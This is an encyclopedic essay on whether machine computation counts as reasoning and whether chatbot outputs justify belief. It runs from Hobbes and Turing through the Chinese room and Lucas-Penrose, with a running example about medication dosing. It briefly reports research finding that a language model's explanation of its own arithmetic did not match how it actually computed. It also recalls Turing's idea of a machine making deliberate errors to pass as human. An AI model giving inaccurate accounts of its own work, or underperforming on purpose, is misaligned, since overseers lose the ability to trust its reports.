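# Machine outputs as grounds for belief: whether computation is reasoning and whether machines can be trusted

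## What is being asked: reasoning, computation, trust and grounds for belief

Philosophers who study machine outputs as grounds for belief mainly ask whether a computational process can be reasoning, and whether a person can trust what a machine produces or only rely on it, as one relies on a chair. Thomas Hobbes gave an early answer to the first question in 1651, when he argued that to reason is to calculate. The question about trust is more recent. It became pressing in the 1970s and 1980s, when mathematicians began to accept proofs that no person had checked in full and philosophers began to separate trust from reliance. Both questions now arise in everyday life, because millions of people ask chatbots questions in plain language and believe the answers.

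### A question about two medicines

A man with a sore back took ibuprofen at noon. At two o'clock his back still hurts, so he asks a chatbot whether he can also take acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). According to the reply, the two drugs work in different ways, and a healthy adult can take both within the daily limit for each. He believes this and takes the tablets. Suppose the reply is true.

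Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 22% use them to learn about treatments. HealthDay reported in April 2026 that 46% of people who had recently used AI for health information had used it to understand a medication's side effects. Nearly all the chatbot users in the June survey called the information at least somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence that the information was true, since a person who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will probably call it helpful too.

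Three questions about this man are easy to confuse. One is whether the machine reasoned. Reasoning, or inference, is moving from some beliefs to another because they support it. The chatbot may have done something like this to get from facts about the two drugs to its conclusion, or it may have produced the right words in a way that doesn't count as reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what even a human being must do to count as inferring; on one influential view, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Another question is what makes the man's belief reasonable, if it is. That depends on his grounds, which may be good whatever went on inside the machine.

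Another question is whether the man trusted the chatbot or only relied on it. To rely on something is to act or believe on the supposition that it will perform as needed. Trust is reliance plus some further attitude, and theories of trust differ over what that attitude is. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that gives way, breaking a vase. The owner may well be disappointed in the shelf, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. If the chatbot's reply about acetaminophen had been false, would it have made sense for the man to feel betrayed?

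A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. A thermometer does not reason, yet a parent who reads 39 degrees on it has excellent grounds for believing that the child has a fever. A pharmacist may reason flawlessly from the pharmacology to the right conclusion and still not deserve trust, because she earns a commission and tells customers whatever sells the more expensive box. And the man might ask a devoted friend who knows nothing about medicine. He would have good reason to trust the friend to be kind and honest, but poor grounds for believing anything the friend said about acetaminophen.

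Some writers on AI build on this separation. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI system's outputs can be justified without the system understanding truth or having intentions, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. They take this from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Much of the dispute is about whether they are right. If they are, someone who only wants to know what to believe can set aside whether the machine reasons.

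### Computation, hand-written and learned

Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or numbers by rules that do not depend on what the symbols mean. To add 36 and 59, for example, a person can start with the right-hand digits, 6 and 9, and look up that pair in a table, which says to write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 3 and 5 make 8, and the carried 1 makes 9, so the result is 95. Someone with the table could get this result without knowing that the digits stand for quantities, and the steps are the same whether the sum is about sheep or milligrams.

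A programmer can write those rules out for a machine, line by line, and anyone who reads the program can then explain why a 5 came out. But the program handles only what its author foresaw. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of this sort for questions much like the man's. It searched each question for the name of the drug, the dose and the time, and compared them with the limits on the product label. The limits are simple. For one common acetaminophen product, they are 1,000 mg every six hours and 3,000 mg in a day. But people do not phrase their worries in the patterns a programmer expects, and of 230 questions, most of them from Reddit, the program could process only 38. It got about a third of those right.

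A neural network instead gets its rules from training. It consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, over an immense number of examples, until its performance improves. The trained network still computes in the sense just given, because it multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the text is about. But no person wrote the procedure or can read it off the weights as they would read a program.

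A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's own models added 36 and 59. One path through the network computed the answer's rough size while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing them. This evidence is limited because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

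Other researchers give different accounts of how language models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that the models process numbers digit by digit in simple arithmetic, and cites a rival proposal that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add them much as one turns the hands of a clock. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), researchers read a model's internal states as it adds. When a digit comes out one too low, they infer that a carry has gone missing inside the network, which sounds more like the addition taught in school. Different models may well have learned different methods. Specialists need months of work to explain how a machine does addition, even though it is a task that children master.

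The chatbot that the man consulted runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The first stage uses vast amounts of text and gives the network its general command of language and facts. In later stages, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether an answer passes a check. To produce a reply, the software splits the man's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The network's layers process these lists, using a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the tokens that matter most for interpreting the others. The network then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

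Many recent models also produce intermediate text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before the answer. In the man's case, it might list what he has taken, note that the two products share no active ingredient, compare each dose with its limit and then answer yes. Each token in this text becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use a result it wrote down earlier. But the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as the story about carrying the 1 suggests.

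### Grounds for belief

Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. It is called justification when it consists of reasons the believer can give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives the example of a detective who believes that Smith is guilty because his fingerprints were on the weapon and he had a motive. She could cite both facts if challenged. Warrant is called entitlement when the believer has it without being able to give reasons. People who remember eating breakfast this morning know that they ate it, though few could construct an argument that memory is accurate. Believers lose their entitlement when they have good reasons for doubt. Someone who knows he has taken a mind-altering drug is not entitled to believe in the three-foot bumblebee he sees.

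The man has some justification if he has checked such replies against the package leaflet before and found them right. Many users could say only that the answer sounded sensible, so whether their beliefs are warranted depends on entitlement. Two of its main defenders explain it differently. Fred Dretske grounded entitlement in the fact that some beliefs are irresistible, writing that "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." This applies to the man's belief that the screen is bright, but hardly to his belief in what it says, which he was free to doubt while he rang a pharmacist. Tyler Burge instead ties warrant to being a good route to truth, and counts "the word of others" among the things people may rely on, other things being equal. On Burge's view the man could be entitled to his belief, provided that a chatbot's output counts as somebody's word.

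One source of belief is testimony, in which one person tells another that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing that your team won last night from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a complete stranger. Reductionists hold that you may believe a speaker only if you have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves come from testimony. They worry that a laxer standard would justify believing any anonymous blogger. Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what they are told unless there is reason for doubt. They point out that small children could otherwise learn nothing from their parents.

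A chatbot poses no special problem for a reductionist about testimony, who needs evidence of a good track record before believing either a chatbot or a stranger. A non-reductionist has to answer the harder question of whether a chatbot is the kind of thing that can give testimony at all.

A belief has a priori warrant when reasoning alone supports it, without observation, experiment or testimony. Anyone who works through the columns can know a priori that 36 and 59 make 95, so a person who takes that sum from a calculator could, in principle, have done without it. Whether two drugs are safe together depends on what they do in human bodies, so the man could not have replaced the chatbot by thinking harder.

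Reliability is the share of a source's answers that are true, over a stated range of questions. The last phrase matters more than it may seem to. Kousar and colleagues put their 230 dosing questions to eight language models, each of which had to choose between yes, no and a verdict that the question left out something essential. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, scored almost the same overall, at 54.3% and 54.8%. They failed in quite different places:

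| Share of questions the model got right | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
| Dose permitted | 87.8% | 51.4% |
| Dose prohibited | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Essential information missing | 9.5% | 78.6% |

The man received a yes, so he needs to know how often a yes is correct. GPT-4o-mini correctly approved 65 permitted doses and wrongly approved 55 prohibited ones, so at most 54% of its approvals were right. For GPT-5.6-terra, the figure is at most 69%. Neither figure is high enough to justify taking tablets on the model's approval, and neither can be read from the overall score. Most of the eight models were small or some years old, and the instructions allowed only a sentence or two of explanation, so these results do not measure what the best systems can do. They do show that "this chatbot is 55% reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies which questions and which answers it covers.

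Measuring reliability also requires knowing the truth independently, which is not always possible. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to the September 2025 version of GPT-5 and to a conventional checker, which applies fixed rules to a curated database. The language model issued 726 warnings of serious interactions, and for 349 of these the checker listed no interaction at all. Many of the 349 were probably errors by the language model, but a rule-based checker can miss combinations that its database leaves out. Ceylan and colleagues treat the checker as a comparator rather than a definitive standard, so their figures strictly measure disagreement between the two machines.

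### What success would show

The philosophical questions do not depend on machines being bad at hard problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist in 2025, and by early 2026 leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. By the end of 2026 the strongest systems could often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They still make mistakes, some of them on easy questions, but an argument that machines cannot reason because they cannot do difficult intellectual work would now start from a false premise.

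The success may be evidence that the machine reasons, or only that training has found some other computation that gives the same answers. A record of past answers supports belief in the next one only if whatever produced the past successes is still at work on the new question, so the difference may matter to the man with the sore back, though a reliabilist may reply that he need not care. We know roughly what produces a thermometer's successes and where it stops working, but we mostly don't know this for a language model. If the model did reason, that would be one explanation of why its success should carry over to untested questions.

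## Reasoning as calculation, from Hobbes to the Chinese room (1651–1980, and replies since)

The oldest argument that machines can reason starts from arithmetic. A clerk adding a column of figures is reasoning, but the steps are so regular that a device can perform them. If all reasoning worked this way, a device could in principle do all of it.

Thomas Hobbes thought that all reasoning works like this. In *Of Reason, and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he called reason "nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. People add more than numbers. Logicians add two names to make a statement, two statements to make a syllogism and many syllogisms to make a proof. For instance, they add "every whale is a mammal" to "every mammal breathes air" and get "every whale breathes air". Lawyers add laws to facts to find out whether someone did wrong.

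Hobbes thought that a reckoner must know what the words mean and begin from definitions. He compared philosophers who skip definitions to people who try to do accounts without knowing the value of "one", "two" and "three". He also objected to taking results on trust. The head of a household who adds up the totals on his bills without checking how each was reached might as well pay the lump sum and trust his accountants. Likewise, someone who borrows conclusions from authors without working them out from definitions "does not know any thing; but onely beleeveth". By that standard, most people who take an answer from a chatbot only believe it.

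### Leibniz's plan

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a German philosopher and mathematician of the next generation, wanted people to reason by literally calculating with ideas. Couturat (2012) reconstructs his plan from letters and drafts in *The Logic of Leibniz*, a French study of 1901 now in English. Leibniz wanted a notation with a character for each simple idea, compound characters for compound ideas, and rules like those of algebra for transforming them. A fallacy would then be a mistake in calculation, as easy to spot as a misspelling. Hobbes had thought that people who dispute an account can only appoint an arbitrator and abide by the verdict, but Leibniz wanted to settle disputes by the calculation itself. Two philosophers who disagreed would say "Let us calculate!" and pick up their pens.

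He even hoped to borrow the accountant's trick of casting out nines. To check that 36 and 59 make 95, one adds up the digits of each number until a single digit is left, counting 9 as 0. This gives 0, 5 and 5, and since 0 and 5 make 5, the sum passes. An answer of 94 would fail. (An answer of 59 would pass, so the check is useful but not perfect.)

Leibniz went beyond Hobbes in holding that, once the notation is in place, the person calculating can stop thinking about what the characters mean. Couturat asks whether this hands reasoning over to a blind mechanism. Leibniz's answer was that people already work this way in any long deduction. Someone multiplying large numbers remembers that eight times seven is 56 without thinking of eight groups of seven things.

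Blindly manipulating characters can lead to truths about things as long as the relations between the characters match the relations between the things. The choice of characters is arbitrary, as Leibniz agreed with Hobbes, but the relations between them are not. Ten looks different in Roman, decimal and binary numerals, but it is twice five in every system.

### Turing's machine and Turing's test

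Leibniz never completed his notation. George Boole turned part of logic into algebra in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed that electrical switches could carry out that algebra, as Hila (2024) recounts in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. Two switches in a row let current through only if both are closed, just as "P and Q" is true only if both parts are.

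Mathematicians still lacked an exact account of what counts as calculating. The English mathematician Alan Turing supplied one. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine with a tape running through it. Each square of the tape holds one symbol or none. The machine scans one square at a time and can be in any of a limited number of conditions. Its condition and the scanned symbol together settle what it does next: it may write or erase a symbol, move one square along, or change condition. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each:

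| Condition | What the machine does | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | prints 0, moves right | B |
| B | moves right | C |
| C | prints 1, moves right | D |
| D | moves right | A |

Turing argued that machines of this kind can do any calculation that a person can do by following rules. "Computer" still meant a person in 1936, and he considered what such a person does with pencil and paper. The person takes in only a few symbols at a glance, so checking whether two references to Theorem 157767733443477 are the same means comparing them figure by figure. The person also has a limited number of states of mind, each corresponding to a condition of the machine. For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing offered a version in which the person does one step, writes a note on how to continue, and goes away. The note replaces the state of mind, and anyone who can follow it could take over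 without being told what the calculation is for.

The same paper put an end to the most ambitious version of Leibniz's plan. Turing proved that no machine can take any formula of a standard system of logic and report whether it is provable. A machine can check a proof that somebody hands it, but no calculation settles every question of this kind, even in pure logic. (Kurt Gödel's related theorem of 1931 later inspired a separate argument that minds are not machines.)

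In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In most later versions, a judge simply tries to tell a machine from a person.

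Turing knew that the imitation game could be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. A machine's failure in the game would therefore prove little about whether it can think. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine succeeds.

Success in Turing's imitation game is also weak evidence that a machine's answers are true. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing later says that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away.

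### How rules about shapes can preserve truth

Turing's game ignores what happens inside the machine, but the American philosopher Jerry Fodor was concerned with inner workings. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he defended the computational theory of mind. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and that rain wets the washing, and so comes to believe that her washing is getting wet. The first two beliefs cause the third, and they also support it. It would be a strange coincidence if these two facts were unrelated.

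According to the theory, to believe something is to have a symbol for it in one's head, stored and used in a certain way. The symbol has both a meaning and a physical form, or shape. Processes in the brain can respond only to the shape, because a meaning can't have physical effects. But logicians had found rules that mention only shapes but never lead from truths to a falsehood, and Turing had shown how a machine could follow such rules. So a brain or a computer could get from one truth to another even though no part of it knew what the symbols meant.

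The simplest example is the rule logicians call modus ponens. A machine's version might read: "Find a line that begins with IF and has THEN in the middle. Compare the text between those words, character by character, with every other line. If one matches exactly, copy out whatever follows THEN." Given "IF the syrup contains acetaminophen THEN the syrup counts towards the limit" and "the syrup contains acetaminophen", the machine writes "the syrup counts towards the limit". Given "IF blick THEN dax" and "blick", it would write "dax" by the same steps.

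The guarantee comes from what IF and THEN mean in elementary logic, where such a line is false only if the first part is true and the second false:

| P | Q | IF P THEN Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The rule applies only when we have both P and "IF P THEN Q". Both are true only in the top row, where Q is also true.

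A machine would also follow a bad rule. Suppose a programmer tells it to match the text after THEN and copy out the text before. From "IF Tom is a whale THEN Tom breathes air" and "Tom breathes air", it would conclude that Tom, who is a cat, is a whale. Pattern matching doesn't favour the truth, so something has to select the good rules, such as a logician, the training of a neural network, or perhaps evolution. Even a good rule guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Given good rules and true premises, a machine can reach true conclusions by matching patterns alone. John Haugeland, another American philosopher, summed this up in 1985: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax here means the shapes and the rules for them, and semantics means what they stand for. It is a further question whether a machine draws an inference by applying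 the rule, and Lewis Carroll had already made that question difficult in 1895.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that manipulating symbols by formal rules is enough to give them meaning. He argued against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind, much as meteorologists use them to study the weather.

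Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a script of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some shapes to others and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

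1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. The man in the room follows a program that produces perfect answers in Chinese.
3. The man understands no Chinese.
4. So following the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A computer running the program gets nothing from it that the man doesn't get.
6. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the program.

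The Chinese room bears on reasoning as well as understanding. When Searle answers questions about the English version of the story, he infers the answers from what he has read about the man and the hamburger. In the Chinese version, he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". Reasoning has to start from beliefs, and he has no beliefs about the man or the hamburger when the story is in Chinese.

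Searle's conclusion is narrower than commonly believed. He thought it obvious that machines can think, since human beings are machines of a kind. He also allowed that people might one day build an artificial thinker, provided it had the brain's power to produce understanding, but he denied that a program could supply this power.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stacks of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

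John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll. He argues that Jekyll may understand Chinese even though Hyde does not, if Jekyll meets whatever other conditions understanding has. A later letter to The New York Review of Books cited Searle's scornful remark about "bits of paper" as evidence that he had misunderstood the systems reply.

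McCarthy has found a real gap in Searle's argument. A computer that can't run a program made for a different machine may be able to run an emulator, a program that imitates the other machine, and the imitated machine can then run the original program. So what is true of the host needn't be true of everything going on inside it. But this shows only that Jekyll could understand. Searle asks what reason there is, apart from the perfect answers, to think that he does, and the two sides disagree about whether perfect answers are enough. Each accuses the other of assuming what it has to prove, and both are partly right.

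Supporters of the robot reply suggest connecting the symbols to the world by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it gets the symbol for a hamburger when there is a hamburger in front of it. Searle replies that this concedes his main point, because it adds something that is not a program. He also argues that the addition wouldn't produce understanding. If he were inside the robot, the signals from the camera would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he would send out others that happen to move the arms, without knowing where the first came from or what the others did.

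In a commentary published with Searle's paper, Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough for having thoughts, but found Searle's answer to the robot reply unconvincing. On many theories of meaning, a symbol stands for hamburgers because hamburgers cause it in the right way. The man inside need not know about this connection, any more than a person needs to know how her optic nerve works to think about what she sees. If Fodor is right, Searle refuted the claim that programs are enough for thought, but not the claim that thinking is computation over symbols with the right connections.

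### Is a wall running a word processor?

In the 1980 paper, Searle also pointed out that one can describe a stomach as processing information, since food goes in, products come out, and some program surely describes what happens in between. He broadened this attack in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that whether something computes at all depends on how an observer describes it. The wall behind him, he wrote, contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Under that description, the wall is running WordStar. If so, scientists could never discover that the brain is a computer, only decide to treat it as one.

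The Australian philosopher David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a computation has a causal structure that most objects lack. A simple machine from Turing's 1950 paper illustrates the point. A wheel clicks once a second through positions 1, 2 and 3 and back to 1, unless someone stops it with a lever. An observer could watch a rock for four seconds and label its successive states 1, 2, 3 and 1, which would match the wheel's movement. But the description of the wheel also includes what the lever would do. If someone had used it at position 2, the wheel would have stayed there. To do the same computation, the rock would need a part that would have had the same effect, and an ordinary rock has no such part. Running a word processor requires meeting an enormous number of these conditions, and there is no reason to think that a wall meets them.

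This rules out the wall, but an observer still has to decide what the physical states mean. Shannon's circuit with two switches in series computes "and" if a closed switch and a flowing current mean "true", but it computes "or" if an open switch and a blocked current mean "true", because opening either switch blocks the current. The causal structure is the same in both cases. It limits what an object can be computing without fixing what the symbols stand for, which was Searle's original complaint.

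### Judgment and caring about the truth

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection before Searle. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own sentences into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He thought judgment draws on the experience of living as a human being among others.

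Weizenbaum accepted that computers might come to produce court rulings and psychiatric diagnoses, but held that people ought not to give them such work. So the later success of machines does not refute him. For someone deciding what to believe, his distinction between what computers can do and what they should be given to do matters most where there is no independent way to check the answer. Researchers can measure how often a machine is right about drug doses, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure its accuracy in judging whether a prisoner deserves mercy.

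Haugeland objected in a 1979 essay that computers "don't give a damn". A person who reasons tries to get things right and minds getting them wrong. A calculator has no standards of its own, so one with a faulty circuit fails only by its owner's standards. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, likewise argues that human-like intelligence requires caring about truth, as well as being able to justify what one says and wanting to do so.

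Caring about the truth involves both behaving in certain ways and having something at stake. The behaviour consists of checking one's work, noticing contradictions and withdrawing mistakes, and training can give a machine at least some of it. It is hard to see what a calculator has at stake, but a thermometer can be accurate without caring about the temperature. Indifference to the truth is a warning sign in people because caring keeps them careful. Something other than caring may make a machine reliable, and its users need evidence that it does.

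### Language models and "zombie reasoning"

Language models don't fit Fodor's picture neatly, because most of the numbers inside them don't stand for a word or a sentence. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network could explain reasoning only by serving as the hardware for a system of symbols. Searle's argument applies to language models with hardly any changes. If we replace the rule book with a list of the model's weights, the man turns each Chinese character into numbers, multiplies and adds for a very long time, and copies out the resulting character, but he understands no more than before.

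Searle considered something like a neural network in 1980, when he answered critics who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The systems reply also applies to this case, so this part of the dispute has changed little since 1980.

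Machines now produce the answers that Searle could only imagine. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who thinks AI can succeed in principle, holds that language models have passed Turing's test with ordinary users who take the output at face value, but not with experts who probe for weaknesses. His January 2026 paper lists 18 requirements for human-like intelligence, many of which he thought the models of the day failed to meet. Some of these gaps have since narrowed. For instance, he doubted that language models could make plans and carry them out, but the strongest systems now complete long software tasks that require both.

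Rapaport also answers the objection that a language model only predicts the next word. He compares this to answering "firing neurons" when asked what he is doing now. The answer is true, but he is also writing an essay, and he is doing it by firing neurons. The comparison shows that a correct description of the mechanism can't by itself rule out reasoning, though it doesn't show that the model reasons.

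In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* (The Pursuit of Liberalism, 2026), the philosopher Rebecca Lowe denies that AI reasons. She argues that it produces the kinds of output a reasoning person would produce, but without any inner life. She calls this "zombie reasoning", after the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. She asks readers whether they would say they had been reasoning if an evil scientist took away their self-awareness for five minutes and manipulated their brain until it yielded a neat set of conclusions. She also points out that people who reason about whether to kill someone, and then do it, are open to blame in a way that nothing incapable of reasoning could be.

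The standard opposing view is functionalism, which holds that what makes something a belief or an inference is its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it fits with the rest of the system. On this view, a process that takes in evidence, draws out consequences and gives up conclusions that turn out to be false is reasoning, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels like anything. A reader who commented under Lowe's essay argued similarly that if zombies are conceivable, then for all anyone can tell, everyone else might be one, yet we correctly say that other people reason. The reader also objected that Lowe's examples don't isolate self-awareness, because the scientist's victim has also lost control of the process, and the knee-jerk reflex, another of her examples, involves no inference.

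Searle answered an argument like the first one in 1980. He said the problem is what I am attributing to other people when I say they have mental states, not how I know that they have them. Lowe could similarly reply that when we say other people reason, we attribute an inner life to them, even though we judge by their behaviour. The point about her examples is harder to answer. People often work something out without being aware of doing so, as when the solution to yesterday's problem comes to them in the shower. If that is reasoning, then reasoning doesn't require awareness of each step, and Lowe would have to explain why it requires awareness at all.

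### If the Chinese room succeeds

Suppose Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese. A woman outside passes in the story about the burned hamburger and asks whether the man ate it, and the reply is that he did not. By Searle's own description, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If she has good reason to think so, the reply is excellent evidence, and the lack of understanding inside the room does not weaken it. Likewise, a zombie pharmacist would, by definition, say exactly what the real pharmacist would say, and so would be right exactly as often.

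Understanding may matter in other ways. If nobody in the room means anything by the answers, the woman may not be entitled to accept them as she would a person's word, and would then need evidence of their accuracy. She may also fall short of full knowledge. Hila argues that language models can reliably pass on information without grasping the reasons for it, and that only someone who grasps those reasons has knowledge in the full sense. This is close to what Hobbes said about the careless head of the household. But Hila's point concerns the woman's own understanding, and the woman would be no better off if a native speaker gave her the answer without the reasons.

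There is also a practical worry that a machine without understanding will go wrong when the questions change. Schank's program had a script for restaurants and might have failed on questions about a funeral. Searle's rule book has no such gaps because he stipulates that its answers are always good. Real machines do have gaps, and people can look for them without settling whether the machines understand. If the Chinese room argument succeeds, the chatbot that the man with the sore back consulted doesn't know what acetaminophen is, but how often its answers about the drug are right is a separate question.

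## Gödel's theorem and the machine one trusts (from 1961)

Searle accepted that the Chinese room gives perfect answers but denied that anything in it understands them. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas had argued in 1961 that for any given machine, there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can see but the machine can't produce. His argument has a gap, because it depends on whether people can know that their own reasoning is free of contradiction. In 2025 two computer scientists used much the same mathematics to prove a theorem about machines that people trust.

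### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules, such as modus ponens, for deriving further sentences from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a sentence and its denial. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to add and multiply whole numbers leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable.

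Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number, so that a claim about what the system can prove becomes a claim about numbers. He then built a sentence, usually called G, which in effect means "This sentence has no proof in the system". If G did have a proof, the system would be strong enough to confirm that the proof exists. It would then prove both G and the denial of G, and so be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof in it, and G is true because that is what it states.

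Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this conditional. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could then prove G.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that a machine has a limited number of parts, and so a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. With enough paper, someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true then corresponds to a theorem of the resulting formal system. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that the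 person is not that machine, and thought he could repeat the argument for any other machine anyone proposed.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a procedure that generates one Gödel sentence after another doesn't help either, because the procedure is itself a rule, and the system that includes it has a further Gödel sentence.

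Turing had already played down this sort of victory in 1950. He said that another machine could always answer a question that the first could not, and that nobody triumphs over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, comparing the dispute to a game in which his opponent names one machine as a model of the mind and Lucas looks for something it can't do. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect and that the question they fail on is rather trivial, but he argued that a single difference would still show that the mind is not the machine.

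### Does Lucas know that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. As *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* points out, the system can prove this conditional too. Lucas goes beyond what the machine can prove only when he adds that the machine is consistent, and he needs some way of knowing that it is.

Lucas may have good grounds for believing that a textbook system of arithmetic is consistent. But the machine in his game is supposed to match everything a human mathematician can prove, and it might have a vast number of rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him. Their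 help might well let him write the sentence down, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent before he could call the sentence true.

Lucas answered this by arguing that if the machine is a model of his mind, it is consistent provided that he is. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than policy. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could produce any sentence, while people who notice that they have contradicted themselves retract something they have said.

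This is a fair description of how people behave, but there may be a contradiction where nobody has looked yet. Lucas mentions the old theory of sets, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. He concludes that we must assume our own consistency "if thought is to be possible at all". He may be right, but an unavoidable assumption can still be false.

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two arguments in the later book and thought the second much more interesting. It runs roughly as follows:

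1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. So I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence, although it is supposed to capture everything I can work out on that assumption.
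5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

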